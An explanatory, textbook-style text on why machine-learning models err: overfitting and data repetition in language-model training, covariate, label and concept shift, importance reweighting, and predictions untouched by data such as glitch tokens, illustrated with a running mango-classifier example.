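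A 40% error on fresh green mangoes could have other causes. The classifier might have memorised its 200 green mangoes, getting all of them right in training but still failing on fresh ones. That would be overfitting, and it would be hard to see in the averages, with a training error of 2.0% and a held-out error of 2.8%. Or perhaps green mangoes are so unpredictable that no rule can do better. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the error on green mangoes separately, which takes more data than people tend to expect. A held-out set of 1,000 mangoes contains only about 20 green ones, so a measured error of 40% would have a standard error of 11 points.

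### Language models trained in a single pass

Large language models are classically trained on each text once. At every step, the training program computes the model's loss on a batch of text before using that batch to adjust the weights. The training loss is therefore measured on text the model has not yet trained on, so it estimates the model's held-out loss at that moment, and the generalisation gap is near zero. Duplicates are the exception, because if a hundred websites have copied an article, the model has already trained on its text when it reaches the later copies.

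If such a model predicts text from its training source badly, overfitting can't be the main reason. That leaves underfitting and irreducible error. A formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to many training runs in 2022, divides the loss further. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens,

> loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E, A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the runs. Lovelace and colleagues explain E as the inherent unpredictability of language, the second term as the cost of a model that is too small, and the third as the cost of too little data. The first is irreducible error and the second is approximation error. The third is harder to classify. The text may never have shown the missing patterns, or it may have shown them and one pass wasn't enough to learn them. Only the second case is underfitting as defined here.

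Training on the same text a second time helps to distinguish the two. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text and compared repeated tokens with fresh ones. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens, measured by the improvement in held-out loss. The models evidently still had a great deal to learn from the text after the first pass.

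In 2020, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi used single-pass training to measure how much reusing data harms image classifiers. They needed far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so they generated six million similar ones with a diffusion model and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. In the "Real World", a network trained on 50,000 images for 100 epochs (passes through the data). In the "Ideal World", the same network trained for the same number of steps on five million images, seeing each image once. They stopped both runs if the Real World training error fell to 1%.

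The two networks had similar error rates on test images, although one had seen 100 times as many different images. The comparison used "soft error", which is 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label. For 500 randomly chosen network designs, the two soft errors were often within 3% of each other. The result also held for real photographs of dogs and birds, where one network trained on 10,000 images for 120 epochs and the other on 155,000 images for fewer than 8 epochs.

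This result matters for how overfitting is defined, because the Real World networks often had a large generalisation gap, yet most of their error on new images would have been there even if they had never trained on the same image twice. Fitting the accidents of the sample had added little error by the time training stopped. More data helped mainly by letting the network keep improving for longer before it had fitted all its training data.

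Nakkiran and colleagues noted limits to the finding. The difference between the two worlds grew with smaller samples and without data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the images). It can also be large in linear regression or where test error goes up and down during training. The result also depends on the measure used. Test loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, differed drastically between the two worlds because repeated training made the networks overconfident.

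### Repeated data and the return of overfitting

Single-pass training is becoming harder to sustain. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used to train language models quadruples. They simulated a future shortage by limiting the training text to 200 million tokens and leaving compute unlimited. When they trained a 300-million-parameter model for more epochs, its held-out loss first fell and then rose, while its training loss kept falling.

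Larger models didn't solve the problem. Even with the number of epochs tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger model had fewer layers, which may have contributed. But when all the models trained for four epochs, training loss fell as size increased and held-out loss eventually rose, as one would expect from overfitting.

Stronger regularisation helped. The best weight decay for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, and with careful tuning the held-out loss fell steadily as the models grew. The fitted curve levels off at 3.43, which is the limit of that method with that amount of text, not the irreducible error of language. Averaging several independently trained models of 300 million parameters did better, with an estimated limit of 3.27. The best members for a large ensemble trained for twice as many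 epochs as the best single model, with half the weight decay. Each was therefore probably more overfitted on its own, but averaging cancels much of the added variance.

Lovelace and colleagues turned the cost of repetition into a formula. They trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. In its simplest form, their law adds one term to the Chinchilla formula:

> loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

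Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra epochs, and P is a constant that measures how readily the model overfits. Extra epochs reduce the third term and increase the fourth, so a model can learn from repeated text while also overfitting to it. A larger N reduces the loss that comes from the model being too small, but makes each repetition more harmful.

They then tested a more detailed version of the law against the Chinchilla law, which treats repeated text as new, using 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute. The settings predicted to be best by the Chinchilla law, 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, gave a perplexity of 20.4 (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). The new law's settings, 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, gave 17.7. Strong weight decay, which had done harm in a single pass, cut P by about 70% and, with enough compute,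 gave better models than the standard setting.

Chai and Xiong also found that larger models do best with fewer repetitions of the same text. With a billion different tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. When the amount of web text grew in proportion to model size, the best number stayed near 4. They trained their models without weight decay, so the exact figures may not hold for other training setups.

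The order of repetition matters too. Replaying each portion of the text many times in a row, instead of returning to it once per epoch, raised held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte and nearly removed the gap between loss on seen and unseen text. Someone looking only at those two losses would diagnose underfitting, although the models in the better runs had seen the same text equally often. Perhaps the models trained with consecutive repeats learned each portion too closely and then forgot it while working on the next.

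Memorising can directly cause underfitting. Jermyn trained the tiny network of Henighan and colleagues on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The network memorised that example and represented four general features instead of the five it would otherwise have learned. When more than five examples were repeated, it memorised five of them and represented no general features.

However, repeating data can sometimes work better than adding new data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines a later stage of training, in which language models learn from long worked examples of reasoning. For the same number of training steps, several epochs on a small set could work better than one pass through a larger set. In one comparison, a model with 7 billion parameters also lost less of its general knowledge when it trained repeatedly on just 200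 examples than when it trained on more varied data.

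## Distribution shift and concept drift: when the world differs from the data

A model that fits its training source almost perfectly can still fail when people use it on cases from a different source. Classifier C failed this way after the mango stall switched to a variety that ripens while still green. Any such difference between the training source and the deployment cases is a distribution shift. Some shifts are harmless, and the right response to the others depends on which part of the distribution has changed.

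### Covariate, label and concept shift

Every combination of an input x and an outcome y has some probability in the training source, and there are two equally valid ways to write it as a product:

> P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

In the first product, P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely each outcome is for that input. For the mangoes, P(x) describes which colours and softnesses the stall sells, and P(y|x) gives the share of good fruit among mangoes with a certain look. In the second product, P(y) is the overall share of good mangoes, and P(x|y) describes what good mangoes look like and what bad ones look like. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which examines models that predict students' answers, sorts shifts by the factor that changes:

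- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes but P(y|x) doesn't. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input.) The stall starts selling more soft mangoes, but a mango with a given look is as likely to be good as before.
- **Label shift:** P(y) changes but P(x|y) doesn't. After a bad harvest fewer mangoes are good, but the good ones look the way good ones always did, and so do the bad ones.
- **Concept shift:** P(y|x) changes, so the same look now means something different. This is what happened to classifier C.

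*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) connects the second product with predicting causes from their effects, such as inferring a disease from its symptoms. An epidemic causes label shift because the disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same.

These categories overlap. Suppose 80% of good mangoes are brown and 20% of bad ones are. If half of all mangoes are good, a brown mango is good with probability 0.8. If a bad harvest cuts the share of good mangoes to 20%, the probability drops to

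> (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

Label shift has therefore changed P(y|x) as well, and a buyer who still trusts brown fruit will get a bad mango half the time. In his lecture notes at Carnegie Mellon University, Cosma Shalizi recommends a type of rule that copes better with this. A rule that accepts at most 5% of the bad mangoes will still do so after the harvest fails, because bad mangoes look the same as before.

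Whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift also depends on what the inputs include. A market might sell two varieties of mango, one that turns brown as it ripens and one that stays green. Among green mangoes, 10% of the browning variety are good, compared with 90% of the other variety. If the browning variety's share of green mangoes falls from 90% to 20%, the probability that a green mango is good rises from 18% to 74%. A buyer who records colour but not variety sees concept shift, while a buyer who also records variety sees covariate shift, because only the mix of varieties has changed.

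Such unrecorded variables are common in practice. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) attributes concept shift between groups of patients to differing standards of care and to unrecorded factors such as genetic alterations. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, point out that a change in a hidden variable that influences both the inputs and the outcome can produce covariate, label and concept shift at once. In one of their simulations, y rises with x within every environment, but a hidden variable differs between environments. A linear regression on the pooled data learned that y falls as x rises. Adding summary statistics of x for each environment, as a rough proxy for the hidden variable, corrected the direction of the relationship.

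Even a change in measurement can cause concept shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) includes a unit mismatch in its list of causes of covariate shift, where a temperature module works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. By the definitions above, this fault also causes concept shift. A reading of 20 used to mean a freezing day and now means a mild one, so the same input goes with different outcomes.

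### Drift over time

Strictly speaking, concept drift is concept shift that happens over time, but researchers use the term inconsistently. In the paper on students' answers, it applies only if P(x) stays the same. Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, apply it when P(x) and P(y|x) both change. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, use the narrow sense but note that some authors mean any distribution shift. Hodge and colleagues group label and concept shift together as "semantic shift". With usage this varied, a diagnosis of "concept drift" may mean little more than that something has changed.

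Shalizi's example of concept drift is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the prevalence of flu from what people typed into a search engine. It stopped working after a while because the relation between searches and illness had changed.

The speed and pattern of drift affect how useful old data are. After a sudden change, such as a new law or a replaced sensor, earlier examples may be worthless or misleading. If the change is gradual, as with tastes, last month's examples are better than last year's, but last year's may still help. If the change recurs, as with the seasons, throwing away old data is a mistake, because last winter's examples will be useful again next winter.

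In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained models on patients admitted to intensive care on weekdays to predict deaths there. They then tested the models on patients admitted at weekends, when the pattern of laboratory tests differs. A network that also modelled which of 21 possible tests staff carried out, and when, transferred better to weekend patients than models that did not.

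Someone who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect can run several models in parallel. In a scheme that Shalizi describes, a new model is started after every k examples and trained on all the later ones. The combined prediction gives more weight to the models that have predicted well. This scheme copes with many kinds of shift, but wastes some data if nothing changes.

Some shifts happen because people react to the model. Spammers rewrite their messages until the filter lets them through. If mango sellers find out that a buyer's classifier rates brown mangoes as good, they may store unripe ones in a way that browns the skin, and brown will stop being a sign of quality. Retraining then helps only until the sellers work out the new rule. The reaction can also be well meant. If a hospital model flags a patient as likely to die and the doctors respond with better treatment, the patient may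 survive and the prediction will look wrong. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique when it concerns government policy.

### A straight line, a curve and a change of inputs

A noise-free example shows how differently covariate shift and concept shift affect a model. The true relationship is y = x², and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With plenty of data, the straight line with the lowest squared error is y = x − 1/6. (Its slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1, and the line passes through the averages, x = 1/2 and y = 1/3.) A quadratic fits the same data exactly. The table gives the mean squared error of both models on three ranges of inputs, before and after the true relationship changes to y = x² + 0.5.

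| Inputs | Line, truth x² | Quadratic, truth x² | Line, truth x² + 0.5 | Quadratic, truth x² + 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (as in training) | 0.0056 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.34 | 0 | 2.59 | 0.25 |

As long as the true relationship between input and output stays the same, the quadratic has no error on any of the three ranges. The line's error nearly triples when all the inputs lie between 0.9 and 1, even though the training data included that range. The line always fit poorly there, predicting 0.83 instead of 1 at x = 1, but better predictions elsewhere kept its average error low over the whole range from 0 to 1. Covariate shift inside the support, the range of inputs that the training source can produce, does harm mainly by putting more inputs where the model already fits poorly. The same thing happened when the classifier that had never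 learned to classify green mangoes was moved to a market full of them.

For inputs between 1 and 2, the line's error is about 240 times its original value. No training example had an input above 1, so the quadratic is right there only because someone chose a family of curves that happens to contain the true one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that covariate and concept shift cannot be distinguished for such inputs, because the training source has no P(y|x) to compare with the new one.

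Concept shift, by contrast, gives the perfect quadratic an error of 0.25 everywhere, and a better fit to the old data could not have prevented it. Concept shift can also reduce a poor model's error by luck. If the true values had dropped by 0.12 instead of rising by 0.5, the line's error between 0.9 and 1 would have shrunk from 0.015 to 0.0007.

With limited data, covariate shift can also reduce performance by moving cases into regions where the model has seen few examples. Bayram and Ahmed trained several standard classifiers on 20,000 points from a bell-shaped distribution, then tested them on shifted or stretched versions of it, keeping the labelling rule the same. With two inputs, the most robust method, random forests, lost 0.1% to 2.08% of its performance. With four inputs, most losses were above 25%, and their size depended mainly on how complicated the true rule was. The classifiers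 also favoured regions where the training points were dense.

A large change in the inputs is therefore only weak evidence that errors have increased. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) compares two sites whose tissue images differed greatly from those of the original site. The model became substantially worse at recognising tumours at only one. According to the paper, a shift does harm when it moves cases towards the boundary between the model's two answers. But people who run models often have to watch the inputs, because the true outcomes arrive late or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adds that the same change in the inputs can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data. Separating these causes generally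 improved the paper's estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would help.

### Reweighting the old data

If the truth isn't a straight line, the best line depends on where the inputs are. For inputs between 0.9 and 1, it is roughly y = 1.9x − 0.90, and its error is below one millionth. Hidetoshi Shimodaira worked out the consequences in 2000, in the paper that introduced the term "covariate shift", according to Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*. If the family of rules contains the truth, ordinary fitting remains the best method for large samples even after the inputs shift. If the family doesn't contain it, the model is "misspecified", and ordinary fitting approaches the best rule for the old inputs, which may be a bad rule for the new ones. To approach the best rule for the new inputs, multiply each training example's loss by the weight

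> density of x among the new inputs / density of x among the old inputs

This works because the weighted average loss over the old inputs equals the ordinary average loss over the new ones, provided P(y|x) hasn't changed. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, calls this the standard approach to covariate shift.

In the example, data points between 0.9 and 1 get a weight of 10 and the rest get 0. The straight line improves greatly, but nine-tenths of the data go unused. The weights would not help the quadratic, which was already right, and would make its fit less precise if the outcomes were noisy. Reddy and colleagues cite a later result that, when the model family contains the truth, no method has a better worst case under covariate shift than ordinary maximum likelihood.

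Shalizi warns that a handful of examples can end up with most of the weight. In the earlier example, the green variety made up 2% of the 10,000 training mangoes and 80% of the new market. If the buyer can tell the varieties apart, each green mango gets a weight of 40 and each of the others about 0.2. The fit now reflects the green variety's share of the new market, but the 10,000 weighted mangoes are equivalent to only about 312 equally weighted ones by a standard measure, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The weights are undefined for inputs that never occurred in training, because the old density there is zero.

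### When the new cases are harder

Deployment error can also rise because the new cases are harder for any predictor. This can't happen in the x² example, where the inputs completely determine the outcome. Suppose that even the best predictor of whether a mango is good, using colour and softness, is wrong about 1% of clearly ripe or clearly unripe mangoes and 30% of borderline ones. Its error is 3.9% at a stall where one mango in ten is borderline, and 12.6% at a market where four in ten are.

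This is covariate shift inside the support, and the model's errors don't come from a poor fit, because even the best possible predictor would do as badly. Neither retraining on fruit from the new market nor reweighting would help. The buyer would need a more informative input, such as smell. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Some of its extra errors probably come from unfamiliar brightness and contrast, which training on night-time images could fix, and some from details that no longer show up in the picture.

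In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues use a measure called "relative regret", which accounts for the difficulty of the new cases. It is the model's error on those cases divided by the lowest error that any rule in the same family could have there, minus 1. At the borderline-heavy market, a model with an error of 12.6% would have a relative regret of zero if its family could do no better. The measure doesn't detect a family that is too simple, since every rule in it may be equally bad. When they applied it to five popular tests of shift between demographic groups, for instance from white men to non-white women, the regret was small. A model trained on the first group was almost as good for the second as one trained on the second group itself.

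### When more training data makes the model worse

Collecting more data from the old source usually does no harm, but under concept shift it can increase the error, even for a well-tuned model. Nguyen and colleagues show this for ridge regression, which fits a linear rule with a penalty on large coefficients.

Suppose a linear model has one input, x, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the training source, y is x plus noise, but in deployment it is 0.3x plus noise. With no data, the penalty keeps the coefficient at 0, so the model always predicts 0 and its squared error in deployment, not counting the noise, is 0.3² = 0.09. With unlimited training data, the coefficient reaches 1, which is correct for the training source, but the deployment error rises to (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. If the deployment slope were 0.8 instead, the error would fall from 0.64 with no data to 0.04 with unlimited data. Unlimited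 data gives a lower error than no data only when the deployment slope is above 0.5.

With many inputs, β is the list of true coefficients in training and β̃ the list in deployment. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which we can set to 1, the error is |β̃|² with no data and |β − β̃|² with unlimited data. Expanding the second expression shows that unlimited data beats no data only if

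> κ cos θ > 1/2

where κ is the length of β̃ divided by the length of β, and θ is the angle between them. More data therefore hurts if the effects of the inputs shrink to less than half their size, or if they keep their size but turn by more than 60 degrees. The amount of noise affects how quickly the error changes with the sample size, but not whether it rises or falls.

Nguyen and colleagues set the penalty to the best value for the training source. This removes double descent, the other way more data can do harm, and the error then rises or falls steadily between the two extremes. It can change direction when the inputs have different variances, because ridge regression needs more data to learn the effects of low-variance inputs. Extra data can help at first and then hurt if the shift affects only the low-variance inputs, or hurt at first and then help if it affects only the high-variance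 ones.

They found the same behaviour in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the transformers to infer a linear rule from worked examples in the input, then changed the rule for the final question without signalling the change. More worked examples improved the answer when the change was small but made it worse when the change was large, which closely matched the theory.

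They also trained simple classifiers on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. In the test images, they swapped some visual features at random between pictures, so those features no longer carried information about the right answer. When few features remained reliable, classifiers trained on more data did worse. The swapping also produces pictures unlike any real digit, so this experiment is not a pure test of concept shift.

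The result depends on what the model predicts before training. With no data, ridge regression gives every input a coefficient of zero, which is a good default if the inputs are about to lose most of their influence. A method with a different default would have a different break-even point. The finding concerns only data from the old source, so it is not an argument against collecting examples of the new relation.

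### Which shifts do the most damage

Most research on distribution shift has concentrated on covariate shift, a change in the inputs. Liu and colleagues tested how well this focus matches real tabular data, such as census records and traffic measurements. They took 169 pairs of places or periods between which a model's accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, and divided each drop between covariate shift and a change in P(y|x). The change in P(y|x) accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs (the paper's introduction gives 80%). It accounted for 89% of a 10.3-point drop when a model predicted incomes in California and then in Puerto Rico, and for all of a 16.1-point drop between taxi data from New York and then Bogotá. Covariate shift dominated in one comparison over time, from 2010 to 2017, and in a comparison between younger and older Californians that Liu and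 colleagues constructed for the purpose.

They suspect that missing variables are the reason, since a census table leaves out much of what determines a person's income. Concept shift should be rarer in photographs and text. A picture of a cat, for example, usually contains everything needed to recognise the cat, and people in different places would label it the same way.

Liu and colleagues counted only pairs with a large drop in accuracy, so their figures show which shifts do damage but not how common each kind is. The count would have missed many covariate shifts inside the support, because these often leave a well-fitted model unharmed.

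Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, emphasise label shift instead. They compared 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks, including hospital readmission and loan repayment, and argue that nearly all real shifts mix the three kinds. Accuracy on new cases from the training source and the change in how common each outcome was together accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy on the shifted cases. This need not conflict with Liu and colleagues' result. A change in P(y) usually changes P(y|x) too, as it did for the brown mangoes, so their method would count much of its effect as concept shift. A change in P(y) can also make the task harder or easier. If 90% of loans are repaid, always predicting repayment is wrong 10% of the time, but if only 60% are repaid, it is wrong 40% of the time.

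The answer also depends on how researchers measure a shift. Jin and colleagues analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same psychology and social science experiments. They tried to predict the result at one site from the data of another, adjusting for recorded characteristics such as age, gender, education and political views. The results still fell outside the predicted ranges too often, so differences in the recorded characteristics couldn't explain all the variation between sites. But when they put both shifts on a standardised scale, the shift in outcomes for people with the same recorded characteristics was often smaller than the shift in the characteristics themselves. Both findings can hold because a big difference in age, for example, explains little if age hardly affects the result. They expect this pattern only where researchers try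 to keep conditions alike, and not where, for instance, one study recruits students and the next only middle-aged people.

The evidence that concept shift causes most of the large drops on tabular data has held up. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised August 2025), an expanded version of the earlier study, covered 172 pairs in 8 datasets and again found changes in P(y|x) to be the most prevalent. Algorithms designed to be robust to shift did no better than ordinary ones, which makes sense if the old data contain little information about the new relation. The earlier study found that even a small set of labelled examples from the new source helped a great deal. It also recommended recording the missing variables, as the second mango buyer did by writing down the variety.

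## No fitting at all: predictions the data never shaped

Classifier D fails at the harbour because its training data, though correct, never included fruit like that. We could call this "no fitting", though the term isn't standard. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021), for example, divides prediction errors into generalisation errors, distributional errors and adversarial errors, which an attacker causes by making small changes to the input. It has no category for predictions that the data never shaped. Hodge and colleagues come closer by separating the situations that a self-driving car's model handles badly because the data hardly covered them, such as a rare traffic sign, from those it handles badly because of how its developers trained it.

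"No fitting" could describe a whole model that was never fitted, a single parameter that no training example affected, or a fitted model's answer to an input outside the support of its training data. The data had a different amount of influence in each case.

### Models that nobody fitted

Suppose again that mangoes are good exactly when their softness is between 0.3 and 0.7. A fruit seller who knows this can write down the two cut-offs without looking at any data set, and the rule will never be wrong, so an unfitted model can be a good one. The seller learned the cut-offs somewhere, but "unfitted" only means that the data set at hand played no part. Writing down a thousand rules and keeping the one that does best on fifty mangoes is fitting, and the chosen rule may be overfitted.

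An untrained neural network is usually a bad model. Its weights are random, so on two equally common classes it is right about half the time on average. It does no better on the training examples than on fresh ones, because neither influenced its weights. Underfitting can also produce high training error with no generalisation gap, but an underfitted model has been trained and still fails to capture a pattern in the data. A program can use an untrained network by accident, for instance when it fails to load the trained weights and starts from random ones.

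### A weight that no example touched

A model can also be well fitted except for one weight. Suppose a linear model predicts a mango's sugar content from its colour, its softness and a third column that is 1 if the mango has been refrigerated and 0 if not. The stall never refrigerates its fruit, so the third column is zero throughout training. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to the average, over the training examples, of

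> 2 × (prediction − outcome) × input

For the refrigeration weight, the input is always zero, so this average is zero however wrong the predictions are. The weight keeps its starting value, say 0.7. In a warehouse full of refrigerated fruit, the model adds 0.7 to every prediction, regardless of the training data on sugar.

Weight decay, which penalises large weights, changes this result. It might shrink every weight by 0.1% at each step. The data pull the other weights back, but the refrigeration weight keeps shrinking, from 0.7 to 0.26 after 1,000 steps and 0.00003 after 10,000. Refrigeration then has almost no effect on the prediction. A weight near zero may be a more sensible default than 0.7, but it doesn't come from the data either. If refrigeration actually lowers the sugar content by 2, both weights are wrong.

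Neither version is overfitting, because no fitting took place. An overfitted weight reflects accidents of the sample, so it would change if the buyer collected another fifty mangoes from the same stall. The refrigeration weight would stay at 0.7 unless training started from a different value. Testing on held-out mangoes from the stall can't reveal the problem, because the refrigeration column is zero for them too.

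If the training data included a single refrigerated mango, the problem would be overfitting rather than an absence of fitting. With no penalty and enough training steps, least squares would set the refrigeration weight to predict that mango's sweetness exactly. If the mango happened to be unusually sweet, the model would predict that all refrigerated mangoes are unusually sweet.

### Glitch tokens

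Large language models contain many untouched weights. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the model's input text into tokens from a fixed list. Developers often compile this list from different text than they later use to train the model. Each token has its own row of weights, its input embedding, which the model looks up whenever the token occurs. This lookup is equivalent to having one input column per token, with a 1 where the token occurs and a 0 everywhere else. A token that never occurs in training has a column of zeros throughout the training data.

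Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, point out that only weight decay can change the embedding row of a token unseen in training, so the row either shrinks towards zero or keeps its starting value. The open model OLMo shows the difference. Version 1 had no weight decay, but version 1.7 applied it to the embeddings, and its rows for unseen tokens are close to zero.

A weight of zero does nothing in the linear model, but in a language model the later layers receive an almost empty row in place of the full ones they received throughout training. The model may then fail to repeat the token, substitute an unrelated word or get stuck repeating itself. Tokens that cause this behaviour are called glitch tokens. The most famous is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which Land and Bartolo's title alludes to.

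For most models, Land and Bartolo rank the tokens by the size of their input rows and take the smallest 2% as candidates. They then prompt the model to repeat each candidate, and count it as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more. Size is a poor guide for some models, which use the same weights to read tokens and to predict them. Every training step lowers the scores of tokens that didn't come next, so even the rows of unseen tokens change. These rows all move in much the same direction, which can be used to identify them. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) presents a different search method, which relies on the tendency of glitch tokens to cluster among the embeddings and found about 63% of them on average.

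Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary. Apart from a large vocabulary, the main cause was a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer and training data came from the same collection, had only 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo v1.7 used the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and had more than 170. Very little text can create such a token. Land and Bartolo traced several in the code model StarCoder2 to a single document each, including a file of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect.

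*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have about 936 tokens with very small rows, which probably never occurred in training. They make up just under 0.5% of the 201,088-token vocabulary listed in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation. Most are harmless, because they are reserved for special purposes or stand for bytes that rarely or never occur in ordinary text. Small rows don't account for every glitch, though. Finke also tested tokens with unusually large rows, many of them fragments of Chinese gambling and pornography advertisements, and the models failed to translate a lot of them. If these tokens had never occurred in training, weight decay should have shrunk their rows too. One reader warned that many factors affect the size of a row and that the weight-decay argument depends on unpublished training details.

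Newer counts are far higher, but they measure something broader. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, and counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. In each vocabulary, 11.9% to 19.5% of tokens failed at least one of these tasks, and 7% to 10% failed the repetition task alone. Training must have touched most of these tokens. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 share a tokenizer and presumably trained on much the same text, yet 22,026 tokens failed in the smaller model and 15,878 in the larger. A token missing from that text would be missing for both models, so much of the difference must come from how well they handled tokens they had seen.

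Still, the rows themselves are clearly part of the problem. One of the models correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library, but it described "fortawesome", which is a single token, as a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with shorter tokens that spell the same text, without changing the model. This fixed 85% of the failures on average, though part of the improvement may be because shorter tokens probably make any word easier to spell and count.

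### Inputs outside the support

Calling D's answers about harbour fruit "unfitted" is more debatable, because D's parameters did come from data. One argument for the name relies on counting. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers all functions that assign one of 19 outputs to each of 19 inputs. Suppose you observe that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Then 19¹⁶ functions fit these observations, and 19¹⁵ of them send 0 to each possible output, so the observations alone don't favour any answer for 0. Most people would still guess that 0 goes to 0 because of an inductive bias, in this case a preference for the rule "output equals input".

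However, this argument is too broad. It applies to every input outside the training data, including the fifty-first mango from the stall, so it would make nearly all predictions unfitted. It also leaves out a difference between D and the refrigeration weight. If you flipped the labels of the stall's mangoes and retrained D, its answers about harbour fruit would probably change too, while the refrigeration weight would stay at 0.7.

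The data shaped D's answers at the harbour but didn't test them. If D had been wrong about fruit like the stall's, training could have corrected it and held-out fruit could have exposed the error. Neither could happen at the harbour, however much stall fruit the buyer collected. "Untested" is therefore more accurate than "unfitted", which applies only in the looser sense that the data left open how the rule should continue. Grouping such answers with untouched weights is still useful in practice, because held-out error is uninformative about both and more data from the old source improves neither. But an untested answer can be right for a good reason, as with the quadratic that remained exact beyond its training range because the truth was also quadratic.

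### What neural networks do far from their data

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examines the inductive bias that can shape a network's predictions outside the support. Xu and colleagues studied networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network can fit almost any curve within the range of its training data. Outside that range, its predictions almost immediately become linear along any straight line leading away from the origin. When they fitted straight lines to these predictions, the lines explained over 99% of the variation. They also proved that the predictions of two-layer networks approach a straight line, under idealised assumptions that include infinite width.

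A ReLU network is therefore likely to predict badly beyond its training data if the true relationship is curved, as Xu and colleagues found with quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. If the relationship is linear, the network can extrapolate correctly, but only if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when some inputs were always negative in training, or when one input never varied. The last case resembles the refrigeration column. If a column is always 1, its weight does get a gradient, but the data can't separate its effect from that of the model's constant term.

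How a network extrapolates depends on its units. A two-layer network whose units square their input extrapolated a quadratic function well, but a four-layer one didn't, because each extra layer raises the degree of the polynomial the network computes. A network therefore extrapolates well when its designer has built in the right kind of curve, which requires knowing something about the function beforehand.

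In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern in networks that process images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions tended towards a constant, which was often close to the best prediction possible without looking at the input. For a classifier, that best prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. The pattern held across eight datasets and three loss functions, with shifts that ranged from added noise to sketches in place of photographs.

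They argue that the layers of a trained network respond mainly to the kinds of signal that occurred in training. An unfamiliar input produces a weaker signal, which fades further from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the network's built-in constants. In their experiments, those constants alone gave roughly the best prediction possible without seeing the input. Such a prediction is still fitted to the outcomes, though hardly to the input.

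These findings need not conflict. Xu and colleagues tested inputs further and further out in one direction, so the input numbers grew. Kang and colleagues mostly used inputs that were strange but not large, such as rotated digits and noisy photographs. They also report exceptions, including images altered to fool the network, and say they can't yet predict when the pattern will hold.

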